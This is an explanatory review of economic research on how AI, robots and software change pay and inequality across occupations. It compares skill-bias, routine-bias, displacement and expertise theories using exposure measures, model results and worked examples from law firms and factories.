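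Two human experts rated the skills required for 200 combinations of skill and task in economists' work, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the language models' ratings. This is reassuring, but the ratings concern work without AI, so job advertisements provide more relevant evidence on simplification. Using Autor and Thompson's vocabulary measure, Althoff and Reichardt found that occupations with more predicted simplification followed the same trend as others before 2022. Afterwards, the language in their advertisements became progressively less specialized. By early 2026, one standard deviation more predicted simplification was associated with a relative decline of 0.4 standard deviations in specialized language. Employers may be asking for less expertise, but they may also be using AI to write the advertisements, which could change the vocabulary without changing the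 job.

Radiology provides a rough test of the model's predictions about occupations. About two-thirds of American radiology departments use AI. Between 2016 and 2024, employment of radiologists grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all workers. Their wages grew by 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for all workers. This fits the model, in which simplifying a job should raise employment and slow wage growth. But an ageing population that needs more scans could also have raised employment, and the model's prediction is for doctors and other health practitioners as a group rather than for radiologists.

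### Lower barriers against higher productivity

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, agree that easier tasks make pay more equal, but they find that AI increases inequality overall. In their main model, each occupation requires a minimum level of expertise, and people choose among all the occupations they qualify for. AI lowers this minimum when it simplifies tasks or takes over the hard ones, and can raise it when it takes over the easy ones.

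Hosseini and Lichtinger's ratings also come from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It scored 19,265 tasks on a five-point scale of expertise, first without AI and then assuming the worker has an AI assistant. The share of tasks at the second-highest level fell from 30 percent to 8 percent. Hosseini and Lichtinger converted the scores into months of training and calculated that an additional 11 percent of the workforce would qualify for the average occupation.

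The share of the workforce that would newly qualify for a job because of AI varies widely between occupations that look equally exposed to it. By one measure, AI can automate about 30 percent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. Teaching assistants would lose grading and preparing course material, which are among their harder tasks, and nearly 30 percent of the workforce would newly qualify for the job. Engineers would lose documentation and record-keeping, which are among their easier tasks, and almost nobody would newly qualify. Few people have close to an aerospace engineer's expertise, so even a large fall in the requirement would allow few more people to qualify.

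AI also saves time, and Hosseini and Lichtinger find that it saves more in expert occupations. The table shows how differences in average pay between occupations change when AI lowers entry barriers, raises productivity or does both.

| What AI changes | Variance of log wages | 90:10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.201 | 3.17 |
| Entry barriers only | 0.187 | 2.90 |
| Productivity only | 0.253 | 3.88 |
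| Both | 0.230 | 3.46 |

Lower barriers alone would reduce the 90:10 ratio by about 9 percent, but the combined effect raises it by about 9 percent. Lower barriers help the worst-paid occupations, because some of their workers leave for better jobs and those who stay become scarcer. Lower barriers hurt occupations in the middle and upper middle, where many new workers can enter. The best-paid occupations lose little, for the same reason as the aerospace engineers, and gain a lot from higher productivity.

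A second version of the model replaces the single scale of expertise with the time it takes to retrain from each occupation to every other. Moving from nursing to medicine is easier than moving from nursing to law, even if doctors and lawyers need equal amounts of expertise. Language models again estimated the retraining times, which average 1.15 years without AI and 0.89 years with it. This change alone reduces the variance of log wages by 9 percent. Half of the reduction happens within five years and 80 percent within nine.

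Some of the movement in this version is hard to believe. The number of lawyers and judges more than doubles, and their pay falls by 17 percent. This happens partly because the model multiplies retraining time by a factor that represents everything else that keeps people out of an occupation, including licences. When AI shortens retraining in the model, it therefore also weakens the barrier from licensing. In practice, an AI tutor may help someone learn law faster without changing the rules on who may appear in court.

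### Why the two AI models disagree

The two models reach opposite conclusions about inequality mainly because they use different values for the elasticity of substitution between occupations. Althoff and Reichardt set it at 1.57, and Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5.

Suppose AI makes lawyers 10 log points more productive and the number of lawyers stays the same. With an elasticity of 5, clients readily buy the extra legal work, and lawyers' relative pay rises by 8 log points. With an elasticity of 1.57, the price of legal work falls so much that their pay rises by only 3.6 log points. If AI instead lets 10 log points more people work as lawyers, their pay falls by 2 log points with the higher elasticity and by 6.4 with the lower one. A higher elasticity therefore means that productivity gains widen pay gaps more and that an increase in the number of lawyers narrows them less.

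Hosseini and Lichtinger derive a condition that shows how much depends on this number. Under some simplifying assumptions, AI makes pay rise more steeply with expertise if

(σ − 1) × GP > GS

σ is the elasticity, GP measures how quickly productivity gains grow with an occupation's expertise, and GS measures how quickly the proportional increase in qualified workers grows with it. They estimate GP at 0.036 and GS at 0.133. With σ at 5, the left side is 0.143, only just larger than the right. With Althoff and Reichardt's 1.57, the left side is 0.02, and AI would make pay rise less steeply with expertise. The result reverses when σ is about 4.7. This condition concerns the return to expertise, not overall inequality, but it suggests the models could predict the same direction of change if they used the same elasticity.

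The lower value has more evidence behind it. Althoff and Reichardt took the midpoint of two published estimates, 1.34 and 1.81, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger only describe 5 as a standard value. Part of the gap may be justified because Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model distinguishes about 900 occupations and Althoff and Reichardt's only 93, and narrower occupations are easier to substitute for one another. Customers can replace a tax preparer with an accountant more easily than they can replace financial work with construction.

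The models also measure different kinds of inequality. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, everyone in an occupation earns the same, so it can't show pay gaps narrowing between stronger and weaker workers in the same job. Althoff and Reichardt include this narrowing, which pushes their estimate further towards equality. They also find that augmentation and automation help high- and low-paid workers by similar proportions, while Hosseini and Lichtinger find productivity gains concentrated in well-paid occupations. Both models leave out new tasks, which could reward expertise that nobody needs yet.

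### People in the same occupation

Two people with equal expertise can fare differently if they are good at different things. In Freund and Mann's model, from *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025), automation changes how much each task matters within a job, as Hosseini and Lichtinger describe it. Suppose two paralegals divide their time equally between drafting and interviewing witnesses. One produces $40 of work an hour when drafting and $20 when interviewing, and the other the reverse, so both average $30. If AI takes over the drafting and they spend all their time on interviews, the first produces $20 an hour and the second $40. Neither their education nor the share of their tasks that AI can do would predict which of them gains.

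The two paralegals would be identical on a single scale of expertise, such as Autor and Thompson's. They can differ in Althoff and Reichardt's model, which has five kinds of skill, but changes in the mix of tasks there have little effect on relative pay compared with simplification. Althoff and Reichardt measure people's strengths with test scores, while Freund and Mann infer them from wages and choices of occupation, which can reflect talents that no test covers. Freund and Mann also leave out simplification and hold workers' skills fixed, so the first paralegal can't become a better interviewer with practice, although they could in Althoff and Reichardt's model.

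Experience can also lose its value when the technology it applies to is replaced. Autor and Thompson cite a model and evidence from Kogan and co-authors (2024) in which new technologies erode the expertise of existing workers, especially older and better-paid ones. A bookkeeper with twenty years of practice on one system has more to lose when a firm replaces it than a recruit who starts on the new one. This can't happen if expertise runs along a single scale, because an expert can then do whatever a less expert person can. But if expertise is tied to particular tools, a job can become more demanding and better paid while the people who used to be best at it lose out. That occupation would appear as a winner in Autor and Thompson's data, which track the average pay of occupations rather than the pay of the same people over time.

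## Why skill bias fits robots and software better than AI

Graduates' relative pay rose while computers and industrial robots spread, so it was natural to infer that technology favours skill. The task models suggest a different explanation, which is that graduates gained because the machines did other people's work. The argument has three premises:

1. When a technology takes over tasks, demand falls for the people who used to do them, relative to everyone else.
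2. Robots and ordinary software mostly took over the tasks of people without degrees, many of them on middle wages.
3. AI can do many of the tasks of people with degrees and high pay.

If all this is true, the pattern that looked like skill bias should weaken as AI spreads, and may reverse. There is good evidence about whose tasks each technology can do. It is much less certain that demand for those workers will fall, because a machine that can do a task may help the person doing it instead of replacing them.

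### Matching patents to jobs

The economist Michael Webb measured whose tasks robots, software and AI each do in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020). Patents describe what a machine is for, so Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from the titles of patents on each technology and looked for the same pairs in about 18,000 descriptions of job tasks.

Suppose an AI patent is called "Method for classifying invoices" and a clerk's job description includes classifying receipts. These give the pairs "classify, invoice" and "classify, receipt". Webb used a dictionary that groups nouns into broader categories, so the pairs match because invoices and receipts are both documents. A task scores higher if its pairs are more common in a technology's patents. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, with more weight on those that workers do often or consider important.

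Because the scores come from what inventors built, they avoid a problem with the usual lists of routine jobs, where an occupation can count as exposed just because employers later needed fewer people in it.

Webb found that exposure to robots fell steadily as pay rose, while exposure to software was highest in the middle of the pay scale. Exposure to AI rose with pay until about the 90th percentile, then dipped slightly. AI at the time meant systems that learn from labelled examples or by trial and error.

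Webb then checked what happened to exposed workers between 1980 and 2010. The table compares an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th percentile in the same industry.

| Technology | Most exposed workers | Difference in employment share | Difference in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Low-paid | 9 to 18 percent lower | 8 to 14 percent lower |
| Software | Middle-paid | 7 to 11 percent lower | 2 to 6 percent lower |

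Employment and wages fell together, which suggests that employers wanted less of this work. If people had left for better jobs, employers would have had to pay more to fill the vacancies. The comparison is within industries, so it doesn't merely reflect the decline of manufacturing. These are averages, however, and there are exceptions such as accounting clerks, whose pay rose.

### Why software fits skill bias only in part

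Skill bias describes the effects of robots well. The least educated workers were the most exposed to robots, and exposure fell at each step up the pay scale, so robots should widen pay gaps across the whole scale.

Software worked differently. Suppose a cleaner earns $10 an hour, a clerk $15 and a manager with a degree $30, and software lowers the clerk's wage to $14. The average wage of the two workers without degrees falls from $12.50 to $12, so the college premium rises from 2.4 to 2.5. But the clerk's lead over the cleaner shrinks from 50 percent to 40 percent. Someone who looked only at the college premium would conclude that technology had favoured skill, and would miss the polarization visible across the whole pay scale.

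The college premium rose in this example because most middle-paid clerks and machine operators had no degree. If graduates had done the clerical work, the same software would have lowered the premium. Skill bias therefore predicts software's effect on graduates fairly well, but it gets the bottom half of the pay scale wrong.

### Webb's forecast for AI

Webb predicted that AI would lower the 90:10 ratio by 4 to 9 percent. That would bring the current American ratio down from about 4.6 to between 4.2 and 4.4. Webb assumed that AI would replace workers in exposed occupations as robots and software did in the past. Because the best-paid jobs are less exposed than those just below them, Webb did not expect AI to reduce the pay of the top 1 percent. The gap between the top 1 percent and other well-paid workers could therefore grow even as the 90:10 ratio falls.

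Webb's results are now mainly useful as history. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, point out that inventors are more likely to patent hardware than a product built on a language model. When they ranked occupations by Webb's AI measure, the top ones were wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians, which are not the jobs people usually worry about when they think of chatbots. Webb's scores also have little correlation with later measures. Both show the same broad relationship with pay, but they differ on which jobs are exposed.

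### Exposure to language models

Most researchers now measure an occupation's exposure to AI with a benchmark that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues built in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could let a worker finish it in half the time with no loss of quality, ½ if the model would need additional software to achieve this, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score across its tasks. For example, if half of a job's tasks score 1, three-tenths score ½ and the rest score 0, the job's exposure is 0.65.

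The original scores came from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) updated them using seven newer models. They gave the models recent news and research about each task and told them to score each one by the step that takes most of the worker's time. The table shows average exposure for each fifth of American workers, ranked by the median wage of their occupation. The last column gives the share of workers in occupations that score above 0.5 on the original benchmark.

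| Fifth of workers by pay | Exposure, 2023 benchmark | Exposure, 2026 index | Share in highly exposed jobs, 2023 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.18 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.25 | 34% |
| Middle | 0.33 | 0.26 | 25% |
| Fourth | 0.44 | 0.41 | 41% |
| Highest | 0.50 | 0.49 | 34% |

Average exposure rises with pay in both indices, as it did in Webb's data. In the last column, however, workers in the second-lowest fifth are as likely to be in a highly exposed job as workers in the highest fifth, presumably because many of them do office work or answer customers' questions. The lowest-paid workers stand out from everyone else more clearly than graduates do.

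Other studies also find only a moderate relationship between exposure and pay. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between exposure to language models and the logarithm of average pay across 767 occupations. Pay accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in exposure. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) averages five measures of exposure to automation and AI, and finds a correlation of 0.30 with pay.

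Exposure to AI is more strongly related to education. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used nine language models to rate jobs' exposure and found that graduates ranked on average 25 percentile points higher than people whose education ended at secondary school. People with less than a secondary education ranked another 12 points lower. But Steele and Cruz, who averaged five measures of exposure, found that it was highest in jobs that usually require a bachelor's degree and lower in those that require a postgraduate degree. Doctors and chief executives, who are among the best-paid workers, had about median exposure.

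The newer ratings widen the differences among professionals. In one version of their index, Mouchel and colleagues adjusted the ratings to match how people use Anthropic's Claude. The adjustment raised the exposure of paralegals, who work mostly with documents, from 0.53 to 0.86. It lowered the exposure of general paediatricians, who have to see patients in person, from 0.48 to 0.05.

### How far to trust the ratings

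Forecasters did not always expect AI to affect well-paid jobs most. Steele and Cruz compared measures of exposure published since 2017. In the oldest, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, exposure falls steeply as pay rises, because Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to be hard to automate. A 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning shows no relationship with pay, partly because it counted high-stakes tasks as unsuitable for machines. In all the measures published since 2020, exposure rises with pay. This change reflects both progress in AI and different assumptions, so agreement among the recent measures is weaker evidence than it looks.

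Another worry is that language models are rating what language models can do. Records of actual use provide a partial check. Steele and Cruz built a measure from what people asked Claude and ChatGPT to do in mid-2025, and found that it also rises with pay. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of research by Anthropic, reports that on a measure that includes actual use, workers in the most exposed occupations tend to be better educated and better paid. But these records also reflect who uses the products. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their ratings to match Claude usage, exposure shifted further towards well-paid jobs. The unadjusted ratings already rose with pay, so this shift doesn't explain away the relationship.

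The number of exposed workers is far less certain than the relationship between exposure and pay. It depends on the score given to tasks that would need additional software, which is ½ in the benchmark. The number of Americans in occupations with exposure above 0.5 is 5.5 million if those tasks score 0 and 74.1 million if they score 1. Data can't determine the right score, because it depends on how much credit to give AI for products that nobody has built yet.

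### A test with British data

Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka (2024), in *Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand*, applied Webb's approach to Britain. They used a language model to compare about 1.3 million patents from 1980 to 2020 with British job descriptions, so that texts with similar meanings could match even if their words differed. AI exposure rose steadily with pay and was highest among graduates. Robot exposure peaked in the middle of the pay scale and was highest among people who had not finished secondary school.

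That peak differs from Webb's finding that robots mainly affect low-paid work, possibly because the keywords used to find robot patents included "system", "computer" and "sensor". Patents with these words in their titles must include a great deal of ordinary computing, so the British measure of robots may partly measure software, which Webb also found to affect middle-paid work most.

The study then looked at each occupation's wage bill, meaning the total pay of its full-time workers, between 2012 and 2022. Among similar occupations in the same industry, wage bills grew about 0.4 percentage points less over five years in those with 10 percent more AI exposure. This supports the view that AI lowers demand for the people whose tasks it can do, but the estimate is imprecise and only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance, which the equivalent estimate for robots doesn't pass.

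The result for graduates is weaker still. Lábaj and colleagues measured how the pay going to graduates changed relative to the pay going to people with a secondary education or less. When they analyzed both technologies together, robot exposure was associated with rising relative demand for graduates and AI exposure with falling demand, as the argument predicts. But when they examined AI alone, the estimated effect was zero. Occupations that resemble many robot patents also tend to resemble many AI patents, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two technologies with only 152 groups of workers. The results also disappeared when they measured the growth in exposure instead of its level.

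Wage bills also grew more slowly where graduates made up a larger share of workers, even after allowing for AI exposure. The paper describes this result in opposite ways, but the estimate is clearly negative. This suggests that something besides AI was reducing demand for British graduates or their pay. Lábaj and colleagues cite research showing that the graduate premium has declined since 1997 in every British region except London. That decline began long before employers could have replaced many graduates with AI.

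### Help or replacement

Exposure scores don't show whether AI will help workers or replace them. Steele and Cruz give the example of analysts who use software to write reports. At first, 10 units of software and 10 units of analysts' time produce 10 reports. An AI upgrade then doubles what the software can do. If software and analysts are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 13.3 reports. If they are close substitutes, with an elasticity of 5, it rises to 14.8, because the analysts' limited time holds back production less.

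The same equation gives the value of an analyst's time. One more hour of analysis adds 78 percent more output than it did before the upgrade if the elasticity is low, but only 8 percent more if it is high. If the extra reports also lower the price of a report by 10 percent, an hour of analysis is worth 60 percent more than before in the first case and about 3 percent less in the second. The technology improved by the same amount in both cases, so an exposure score would be the same for both.

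This uncertainty matters for inequality because well-paid workers are the most exposed. Suppose AI saves a fifth of the working time that the 2023 benchmark counts as exposed. That is 10 percent of all working time for the best-paid fifth of workers and 3.5 percent for the lowest-paid fifth. If AI saves this time by taking over whole tasks, Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for displaced tasks implies that the best-paid group's relative pay falls by about 4 log points, with an elasticity of 1.62. If AI instead makes people faster at tasks they keep, the canonical model implies that the group's relative pay rises by about 2.6 log points. The same exposure scores can therefore support opposite predictions, although the sizes are only illustrative because the elasticity was estimated for graduates and non-graduates.

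Records of Claude use give some idea of which is more common. Anthropic counts a request as augmentation when the user stays in control, for example by asking for comments on a draft, and as automation when the user hands over the task. In August 2025, about 40 percent of requests through Claude's consumer service were automation, compared with about 70 percent through the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Steele and Cruz found that occupations with the most augmentation paid up to $7,000 a year more than those with the most automation. The difference is modest, but it suggests that well-paid workers are somewhat more likely to use AI as an assistant.

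These categories describe a conversation, not what happens to employment. Suppose a partner at a law firm works through a memo with Claude, correcting it at each step. Anthropic would count this as augmentation, but a junior lawyer who would otherwise have written the memo has lost that work.

### Who uses AI at work

If AI mostly helps the people who use it, it matters who uses it. In the American surveys that Althoff and Reichardt used, better-educated workers used AI more than less educated workers in the same occupation. Graduates therefore seem to use AI more for reasons beyond having jobs in which it is more useful. They may have more freedom to decide how they work, or find it easier to judge whether an answer is right.

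Differences between occupations add to this gap. According to *Nine Raters, One Index*, the share of workers who reported using AI software at work rose from 18 percent in late 2023 to 25 percent in the first half of 2024. All of the growth was in the more exposed jobs, which graduates are more likely to have. AI has spread so quickly that these figures are already old, and the gap may have narrowed since.

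Surveys of use can also make AI look more helpful to workers than it is. When a company installs software that answers customers' emails, the people who used to answer them may never use AI themselves, and if they lose their jobs, surveys of workers no longer include them. High use among graduates is therefore good evidence that many of them find AI helpful, but it is little help in estimating how many of them AI replaces.

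### AI's effects before late 2022

Studies of earlier AI systems did not consistently find that exposed workers lost out. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2019) linked progress in applications such as image recognition and translation to the abilities that each American occupation requires. Wages grew slightly faster in occupations more affected by this progress, mainly in the better-paid ones, and employment did not change. These findings are closer to what skill bias predicts than to Webb's forecast.

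European evidence is also fairly positive. Lábaj and colleagues summarize a study by Dario Guarascio, Jelena Reljic and Roman Stöllinger, who found that regions with more AI exposure had better employment growth between 2011 and 2018. But the effect was negative in regions that also used robots heavily. A region's employment can also grow because successful firms hire cleaners and drivers, so the study doesn't show that the exposed workers gained.

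Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo (2022) studied employers instead, using American job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. As Steele and Cruz report, firms whose work was more exposed to AI advertised more jobs that required AI skills and fewer jobs of other kinds, which looks like replacement within firms. But Acemoglu and his colleagues found no detectable effect on employment or wages across exposed occupations and industries as a whole, probably because few firms used AI at the time.

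These findings are compatible. Some employers may have replaced workers with AI while it remained too rare overall to affect national wages, and well-paid occupations may have been growing for other reasons. The findings are also a limited guide to the present. A language model can do much more of a graduate's job than an image-recognition system, which can help a radiologist but can't write the report.

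### The case that AI favours skill after all

The evidence above about exposure is compatible with AI being skill-biased. Educated people may gain precisely because AI overlaps most with their work. A lawyer who drafts faster can take on more cases, while a cleaner has few tasks that a language model could speed up. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that AI saves more time in occupations that require more expertise, which supports this view.

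Graduates also have advantages that exposure scores don't measure. They use AI more than other people in the same occupation, and if Hassan and colleagues are right, they have an advantage while the tools are still hard to learn. They are more likely to notice when an AI system has made up a legal case or misread accounts, so employers may pay them to check its work. AI also creates new tasks, and since the late 1980s new tasks in American industries have gone mainly to graduates. If all this continues, demand for graduates could rise even as machines take over much of their current work.

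This case is plausible, but it depends on people remaining necessary for most of the tasks that AI speeds up. An accountant who checks an AI system's work is valuable only while the system makes mistakes that an accountant can catch. The case also depends on customers wanting much more legal advice or accounting when it gets cheaper.

The case is also stronger for some graduates than for others. Surgeons and chief executives have only moderate exposure, and they could gain from cheaper research and paperwork while keeping the central parts of their jobs. Paralegals and market research analysts have much higher exposure, and many of them have a bachelor's degree at most. AI could therefore lower the college premium, as Webb's forecast suggests, while raising the pay of the most skilled graduates and increasing inequality among graduates.

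## What each theory predicts for different kinds of task

The four theories predict the same thing for many combinations of task and technology, so most evidence can't distinguish between them. They differ over who loses ground. Under skill bias, it is less educated workers; under routine bias, people whose work follows written rules; under displacement (Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model), whoever did the tasks that machines take over; and under the expertise theory, people left with easier tasks.

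The table applies the theories to five kinds of task. Here "robots" excludes machines that AI controls, and "AI" means systems without a body. Workers "gain" or "lose" when their pay rises or falls relative to other people's. One asterisk marks a prediction that only the expertise theory contradicts, because it implies that people who keep their jobs can gain if machines take the easier part of the work. Two asterisks mark a wider disagreement among the theories.

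| Task | Robots | Software | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual (assembly-line welding) | Do the task. Production workers lose.* | Does the task by controlling machine tools. Machine operators lose.* | Adds little without a robot. No direct change. |
| Routine cognitive (bookkeeping) | Can't do the task. Clerks gain on production workers. | Does the task. Clerks lose to both managers and cleaners.** | Does the irregular cases that software left. Clerks lose to cleaners.** |
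| Non-routine analytic (drafting contracts) | Can't do the task. Graduates gain on production workers. | Helps people do the task. Graduates gain. | Does much of the task. Graduates may gain or lose.** |
| Interpersonal (selling, negotiating, managing) | Can't do the task. Managers gain on production workers. | Gives people better information. Managers gain. | Does much of what happens by phone or text. Telephone sales staff lose, and managers may gain.** |
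| Non-routine manual (cleaning) | Mostly can't do the task. Cleaners gain on production workers.** | Can't do the task. Cleaners gain on clerks.** | Can't do the task without a robot. Cleaners gain on office workers.** |

Skill bias predicts that cleaners lose because they are among the least skilled workers, whether or not a machine can do their work. Routine bias and displacement instead predict that cleaners gain relative to the workers whom machines replace, unless those workers take cleaning jobs and push down cleaners' pay.

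### A welding robot

If a car factory buys a robot to weld door frames, skill bias predicts that welders lose relative to engineers, because few welders have degrees. Routine bias predicts the same for welders on an assembly line, because every door arrives in the same position, but not for welders who repair ships, because every joint is different. The displacement theory adds that the ship welders' pay also falls if car welders apply for their jobs. A car welder on a union wage also loses any part of that wage that no other employer would match.

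The expertise theory's prediction for welders depends on which welds the robot does. If the robot does the long, straight seams and leaves people the awkward joints, the factory employs fewer welders and pays them more. If it does the precise welds and leaves people to load parts, welders end up earning what loaders earn. Webb found that pay and employment both fell in occupations exposed to robots, which suggests that simple displacement has been more common than either outcome.

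The expertise theory doesn't cover cases where almost no work is left, such as the lathe and milling machine operators whom Autor and Thompson dropped from their employment test.

### Bookkeeping software

Bookkeeping is a better test because bookkeepers are middle-skilled workers. If a program records transactions and balances the accounts, skill bias predicts that bookkeepers fall behind accountants but stay ahead of cleaners. Routine bias and displacement predict that they lose ground to both.

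The expertise theory predicts different results for accounting clerks and payroll clerks. In 1980, accounting clerks were at the 28th percentile of pay and payroll clerks at the 33rd. Both did a lot of routine office work, so routine bias predicts similar losses for them. But Autor and Thompson calculated that removing every routine task would raise the average expertise of accounting clerks' work by about two standard deviations and lower that of payroll clerks' work by about as much. Software that takes over these tasks should therefore help the accounting clerks who keep their jobs and reduce payroll clerks' pay.

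### AI that drafts contracts

Consider a law firm where a paralegal fills in standard agreements, a junior lawyer drafts the unusual clauses, and a partner negotiates with the other side. The firm then starts using AI that writes a complete first draft.

Skill bias predicts that both lawyers gain relative to the paralegal because they have more education. It doesn't distinguish between the lawyers, who have the same degree, unless skill includes experience, in which case the partner gains relative to the junior.

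Routine-biased theory makes predictions about only some of a paralegal's work. Filling in a standard lease was already routine before AI, because a programmer could write rules for it. Drafting a one-off clause was not routine, and the theory doesn't predict what happens when a machine can do it without written rules.

In the displacement theory, the result depends on who used to do the drafting. Suppose AI takes over 20 percent of the junior lawyers' work, 10 percent of the paralegals' and none of the partners'. With Althoff and Reichardt's elasticity of substitution between occupations, 1.57, junior lawyers' pay falls by about 13 log points relative to partners' and about 6 relative to paralegals'. Junior lawyers fall further behind partners and lose some of their lead over paralegals, but an average for all lawyers would show neither change.

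The expertise theory's prediction also depends on what else each person does. Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10. Filing documents is a 2, interviewing witnesses a 4, explaining terms to a client's staff a 5, drafting a 6, checking a draft a 7 and negotiating a 9. A job requires someone who can do its hardest remaining task.

The junior lawyer used to draft and explain terms, which required expertise at level 6. If AI does the drafting and the partner checks it, the junior loses the expert part of the job. The requirement falls to 5, more people can do the work, and pay falls. If the junior checks the drafts instead, the requirement rises to 7, so the firm hires fewer juniors and pays them more. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) reaches the second result in a model where AI takes over junior work and juniors check its output, so they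 need more knowledge as the AI becomes more capable.

That gain for junior lawyers may not last, because employers will pay less for checking as the drafts improve. Lawyers also learn to check contracts partly by writing them, so if a firm stops asking juniors to draft, few of them may be able to check.

Drafting is the part of the partner's job that requires less expertise. The job still requires an expertise level of 9, and the partner can spend more time negotiating, so the theory predicts higher pay. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* divides legal work similarly. First-year associates draft memos, while partners manage clients and develop strategy, so AI can do more of what associates do than of what partners do.

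The partner's position is weaker if AI also answers the legal questions that juniors used to bring to the partner, because it then replaces scarce expertise. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, this use of AI lowers the skill that firms need from juniors. The same tool can therefore raise or lower the skill a junior job requires, depending on whether it does the junior's work or the senior's. Partners also usually own a share of the firm, so their profits could fall if clients refuse to pay for hours of drafting that AI did in minutes, even as the partners' own work becomes more valuable.

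Drafting is the paralegal's most expert task. If AI takes it over, the hardest remaining task is interviewing witnesses, so the expertise the job requires falls from 6 to 4. More people can then do the job, which lowers its pay and should raise employment relative to other occupations. But AI may also make the unusual clauses easy enough for the firm to move them from the junior lawyer to the paralegal. If drafting with AI requires expertise of 5, the paralegal keeps some advantage over an untrained office worker, though less than before.

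Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that one technology can make elite occupations harder to enter and others easier. AI that drafts contracts could do both within a single law firm. If AI does the drafting and partners check it, the displacement and expertise theories both predict that partners gain relative to juniors. If juniors do the checking instead, the theories' predictions differ. In either case, licensing rules keep paralegals out of lawyers' jobs.

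The November 2025 version of Althoff and Reichardt's paper describes a similar case, management consultants. The consulting tasks that AI can do alone are at the 87th percentile of skill requirements on average, while the others, mostly interviewing and coordinating people, are at the 66th, so AI takes over the more expert part of the job. For business specialists, the wider group that includes consultants, the model predicts that wages will stay the same while the average worker's wages rise by 24 percent. It also predicts that employment in the group will fall by 4 percent, presumably because automation removes some of the work, even though easier work should attract more people. Legal occupations rank 19th out of 22 groups for predicted growth in total pay, but that ranking doesn't separate partners from paralegals.

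### AI that controls robots

Cleaners and cooks have been fairly safe from AI because language models can't handle physical objects, but that is starting to change. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, then worked in ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written.

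The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, which resembles factory work. Results were much worse for housework. Across all the models, 90 attempts put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. These results roughly follow the old division between routine and non-routine manual work.

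That division may not last long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of systems built to control robots.

Companies are also testing humanoids in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. Humanoids running DeepMind's models sorted metal brackets with 96 percent success on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line. With one failure in 25, someone might still have to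 stand by, so the result doesn't show that the robots save labour. In DeepMind's other tests, success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing a toolbox but reached only 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026).

BMW is expanding its tests of humanoid robots in South Carolina and Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). Tesla has started producing humanoids in California and could ship them to customers in 2027, according to Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026).

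Firms will replace workers only if the robots are cheaper. Playground projects that if progress continues at its recent pace, within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, taking minutes and costing about $12 for each. A full-time American worker at the 10th percentile earns roughly $16 an hour, so $12 buys about 45 minutes of that worker's time. At that price, a robot would cost more than a person who clears a table in five minutes.

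If costs fall far enough, AI could look skill-biased again. The displacement theory predicts that the college premium rises when machines take over cleaning, cooking and driving, because non-graduates do most of that work. The premium could therefore fall while AI mostly works on documents and rise later as robots spread.

The November 2025 version of Althoff and Reichardt's paper compares generative AI alone with AI that can also handle objects and drive vehicles, but doesn't compare either with older robots or ordinary software. With generative AI alone, an occupation's usual level of education has little to do with whether its total pay grows. When AI gains physical abilities, occupations with more educated workers do much better. Total pay in food preparation, farming, production and transport goes from large gains to large losses, while in teaching and social work it more than doubles.

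Average wages rise by 39 percent with physical abilities and by 24 percent without them, and inequality falls in both cases. Many low-paid occupations shrink, but inequality can still fall because people in the model can move to other work that AI has made easier. Changing occupation costs them the equivalent of 29 percent of a year's wage. The results describe an economy that has fully adjusted, so they are little help in predicting how a 55-year-old truck driver who had to become a teacher would fare.

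### Observations that would separate the theories

The simplest test is whether the skill premium rises or falls as AI spreads. Skill bias predicts that it rises. Displacement predicts that it falls if AI takes a larger share of graduates' tasks than of other people's, unless graduates also get most of the new work. Routine bias and expertise don't predict a direction. A fall larger than the growing supply of graduates could explain would count against skill bias if AI were the cause, but it wouldn't show whether AI had replaced graduates or made their work easy enough for others to do. A rise would also be ambiguous once AI-controlled robots were common.

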